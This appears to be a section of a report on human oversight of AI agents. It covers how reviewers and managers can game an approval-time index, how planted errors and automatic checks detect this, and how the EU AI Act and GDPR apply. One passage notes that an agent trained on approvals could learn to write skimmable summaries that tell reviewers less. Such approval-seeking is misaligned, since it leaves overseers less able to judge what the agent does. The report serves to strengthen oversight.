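Approval time is the easiest signal to game. If the reading floor for a 300-word request is 40 seconds, a reviewer can open it, look away and click after 41. The log will show many approvals just above the floor. Suppose 10 approvals used to take 30 to 40 seconds and another 10 took 40 to 50. If the counts change to 1 and 19 after the company announces the target, the reviewer has probably learned to wait. Someone who had started reading properly would more likely have times spread over a minute or two.

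A reviewer can also inflate review times by opening ten requests at once. After one minute, the log records ten minutes of review, so comparing total logged time with elapsed time exposes the overlap. Planted errors provide a more general test. If a team's approval times double but its catch rate stays the same, the extra time isn't helping it catch errors, whether or not anyone is gaming the index.

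Reviewers can improve their rationale scores by pasting boilerplate or having an AI describe checks that nobody made. Boilerplate shows up as repeated wording, and system records can show that a check never happened. But a reviewer may learn to run the search and ignore the result, which leaves a genuine record. A planted error can expose this too, if the check named in the rationale would have found the error. For example, the planted error might be a proposal to delete a table that a report queried last week. A reviewer who writes "I searched the last 90 days of the query log and found no reads" either didn't search, searched for the wrong thing or didn't read the result.

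To avoid clusters, a reviewer can dismiss one unread request every half hour instead of ten before lunch. This may make the gaps between dismissals too regular, so a strongly negative burstiness coefficient over many dismissals is worth investigating. A reviewer can also leave unwanted requests open until they expire, so the log should count expired requests separately. Spacing out dismissals also makes a faulty agent wait longer for an answer, so reviewers would score better by providing worse service.

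Some reviewers may reject a few sound requests to avoid looking like they approve everything, especially if their manager believes that anyone who never overrides the agent isn't reviewing. The safest requests to reject are harmless ones that the agent will submit again. In the log, rejections would be concentrated among low-risk requests, and many of the rejected requests would return unchanged and be approved. In tests that mix planted errors with sound requests, these reviewers would reject more of the sound requests without catching more of the errors.

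Managers can also game the index. If it covers only high-risk requests, moving the slowest kinds of request into a lower risk class immediately improves everyone's score, so the log should record every change to the risk rules. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train an agent, which can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. A shorter request also has a lower reading floor, so an agent trained this way could improve its reviewers' speed scores while telling them less.

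### Whether the reviewer or the gate is at fault

A bad score may reflect a careless reviewer or a gate that sends too many requests with too little information. Mitchell and colleagues put most of the responsibility on design. They argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but that developers and companies leave almost all of it to users, telling them to double-check the agent without giving them effective means to do so. They add that long use of automation erodes the skills and awareness that checking requires, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. On this view, when companies respond to a bad score by demanding more vigilance, their own systems are making reviewers less vigilant.

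The argument about workload is stronger than the one about skills because it relies only on arithmetic. Suppose a gate sends a reviewer 60 high-risk requests a day and a proper check takes four minutes. A reviewer with one hour a day can check 15 of them, so at least 75% will go without a proper check, however conscientious the reviewer is. If a company demands a good score under these conditions, reviewers are more likely to wait before responding and enter boilerplate than to check properly. The evidence that using agents erodes people's skills is less direct, and some people may adapt as they gain experience.

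The EDPS also warns against making operators scapegoats. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS recommends asking why the system allowed so many alerts and why the procedures didn't help. It cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such operators "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) adds that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational to defer to the machine. Deferring is sensible for an employee who would miss a deadline by checking and whose manager never asks about checks.

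*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists conscientiousness, tiredness and accountability for outcomes, alongside workload and design, among the factors that research has linked to automation bias. The experiments with students also found that some forms of accountability reduced it. If nobody has to answer for an approval, reviewers can skip the extra work of checking carefully and lose nothing. A person harmed by a wrong approval can also reasonably expect that someone with the time and authority to stop it will have to explain why they didn't.

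The fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car in Arizona shows why it can be wrong to choose only one explanation. The safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber's design didn't adequately ensure that drivers watched the road.

Accountability also works only if people are accountable for the right thing. Robodebt's employees were accountable for volume. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Putting reviewers' names on approvals will probably not make them more careful if they expect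 their manager to value speed.

A company can investigate the cause by having the same people work at several gates. The figures in this invented example are the share of high-risk approvals that took less time than the reading floor.

| | Deployment gate | Data-access gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 62% | 8% |
| Reviewer B | 58% | 11% |
| Reviewer C | 65% | 47% |

Everyone rushes at the deployment gate, so the company should examine that gate first. C also rushes at the data-access gate, where A and B don't, so someone should read C's decisions there. The comparison requires that the reviewers handle similar requests and make enough decisions to rule out chance. Even then, C may be faster at that gate because C is the expert who wrote the access rules.

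### Responses to a bad score

Sending reviewers fewer requests is the most direct response to overload. It can also make errors easier to find, because people miss rare errors more often than common ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are wrong, and an automatic rule approves 90% of the sound ones. The reviewer sees the remaining 99 sound requests and the 10 wrong ones, so the share of errors rises from 1% to 9%. But the rule may also approve some wrong requests, which no person will see. Fewer requests also don't guarantee careful review. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules still approved two thirds of the overreach that reached them.

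Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. This gives the reviewer more context for each change, but it works only for actions that someone can undo, which rules out sending an email to a customer.

More context can help reviewers, though explanations from the agent may not. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of machine recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. It is safer to give reviewers evidence they can use to test the agent's claim, such as the list of permissions a role grants.

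Breaks and rotation are sensible responses to fatigue, but there appear to be no trials of either with people who approve agents' actions. A reviewer who rotates in may not know the system, so rotation is more likely to help when teams do similar work.

Adding a second reviewer may improve safety less than expected. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. But if the second person sees the first approval and catches only 20% of what the first missed, the total is 68%. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between reviewers who work one after the other and those who decide separately without seeing each other's answers. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error, which is a reason to doubt that two people working side by side will check independently. A second reviewer can also increase false rejections. If each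 reviewer independently rejects 6% of sound requests and either can block an action, together they will block about 12% of sound requests.

The evidence for training is better, particularly for training that exposes people to the system's mistakes. The EDPS cites research in which such exposure reduced automation bias, and in Skitka's work, explicit training about both kinds of error reduced commission errors. It is less clear how long the benefit lasts, since the extra caution in the coding study seemed to fade after a single correct task. Spatola reports that people in his experiments relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He gives no figures, but his suggestion to test people after repeated use is good, because a test on the last day of a course would miss this decline.

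Automatic checking has the strongest single result, because Anthropic's check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its human testers did. But it missed 116 of 1,053, and a company's result with its own agents could be quite different. Automatic checks suit rules that software can verify, such as whether a role grants more access than the task requires, but people still have to judge whether the task is a good idea.

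It makes sense to start by removing targets that reward fast approval and cutting out requests that don't need human review, because training can't give reviewers enough time for 60 checks in an hour. The company can then add automatic checks and training, and use planted errors to see whether the catch rate improves. If it judges the changes by the index instead, a better score may only mean that reviewers have learned how the index works.

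### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting its output automatically or too much, and override or stop the system. The article doesn't prescribe a metric, a minimum catch rate or a limit on approval speed.

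These duties cover high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. They usually won't cover a coding agent that asks to run tests. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

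The standards may eventually cover measurement in more detail. A provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. In its non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), lists a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the article for making the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when the company using the system controls the workload, training and incentives that help cause it. A separate article requires that company to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that both companies have to address the bias where they control its causes.

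They also worry that providers will treat awareness as a matter of displaying a warning, which they argue isn't enough because the article requires oversight to be effective. Skitka's result with the word "Verify" supports their concern. But they also worry that a provider that wants to show it has dealt with automation bias may encourage people to reject too many recommendations, and wrongly rejecting a sound one can also harm someone.

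The EDPS report gives a fuller account of what oversight requires, though it doesn't interpret the law. Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions: the means to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. An approval log provides some evidence about whether reviewers have the means to intervene, but very little about the other three conditions. The EDPS also calls for standard metrics of how well human oversight works, since no such metrics exist yet.

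### What a good score could prove to a regulator

A good score could be relevant evidence that a company monitors its reviewers and that they usually spend enough time to read what they approve. Laux and Ruschemeier expect disputes over automation bias to depend mainly on expert testimony, and suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. They also point out that one decision is rarely enough to establish bias. For the same reason, a good average over a year is weak evidence that someone checked the one decision in dispute.

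The score couldn't prove that oversight was effective, because reviewers can spend time on every request and still miss the errors. Catch rates and false rejection rates from tests with planted errors would be much better evidence, along with a record of what the company changed when the results were poor. High agreement with the system is also ambiguous. An audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that this rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently officers judged.

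For some decisions, people disagree about which recommendations are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own 80% minimum. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's threshold. Planting a recommendation like this as an error would test whether reviewers agree with whoever planted it.

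A good score also couldn't settle whether a decision counts as automated under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on SCHUFA's automated score, even though a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

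### Limits on monitoring the reviewers

Approval logs that identify reviewers are personal data, so the GDPR protects the reviewers. The company needs a lawful basis for the monitoring, must tell reviewers what it collects and why, and may collect only what it needs for that purpose. It can't freely reuse data from a safety program to decide bonuses. Intensive monitoring may require a formal assessment of the risks to employees, and national employment law may add requirements, such as involving a works council. The duty to inform reviewers limits how much of the index the company can keep secret to prevent gaming.

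Reviewers also have rights under Article 22. A company that automatically dismissed reviewers whose index passed a limit would be making the kind of decision the article restricts. Adding a manager who approves every dismissal based on the index might not solve the problem, for the reason the SCHUFA case illustrates.

The AI Act may apply to the index itself, because the high-risk list includes AI for monitoring employees and evaluating their performance, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A fixed formula that averages three shares probably isn't AI in the legal sense, but that is less clear if a language model scores the rationales. If the company used the results only to redesign gates, it could more easily argue that it isn't evaluating employees, though the index would still have to avoid tracking individuals.

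Some signals are best left out. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces among banned practices, so a company that used AI to infer reviewers' frustration from their faces or pulses would be taking a serious legal risk. It would also gain little, since neither gaze nor pulse reliably distinguished the defects reviewers caught from those they missed in the coding study.
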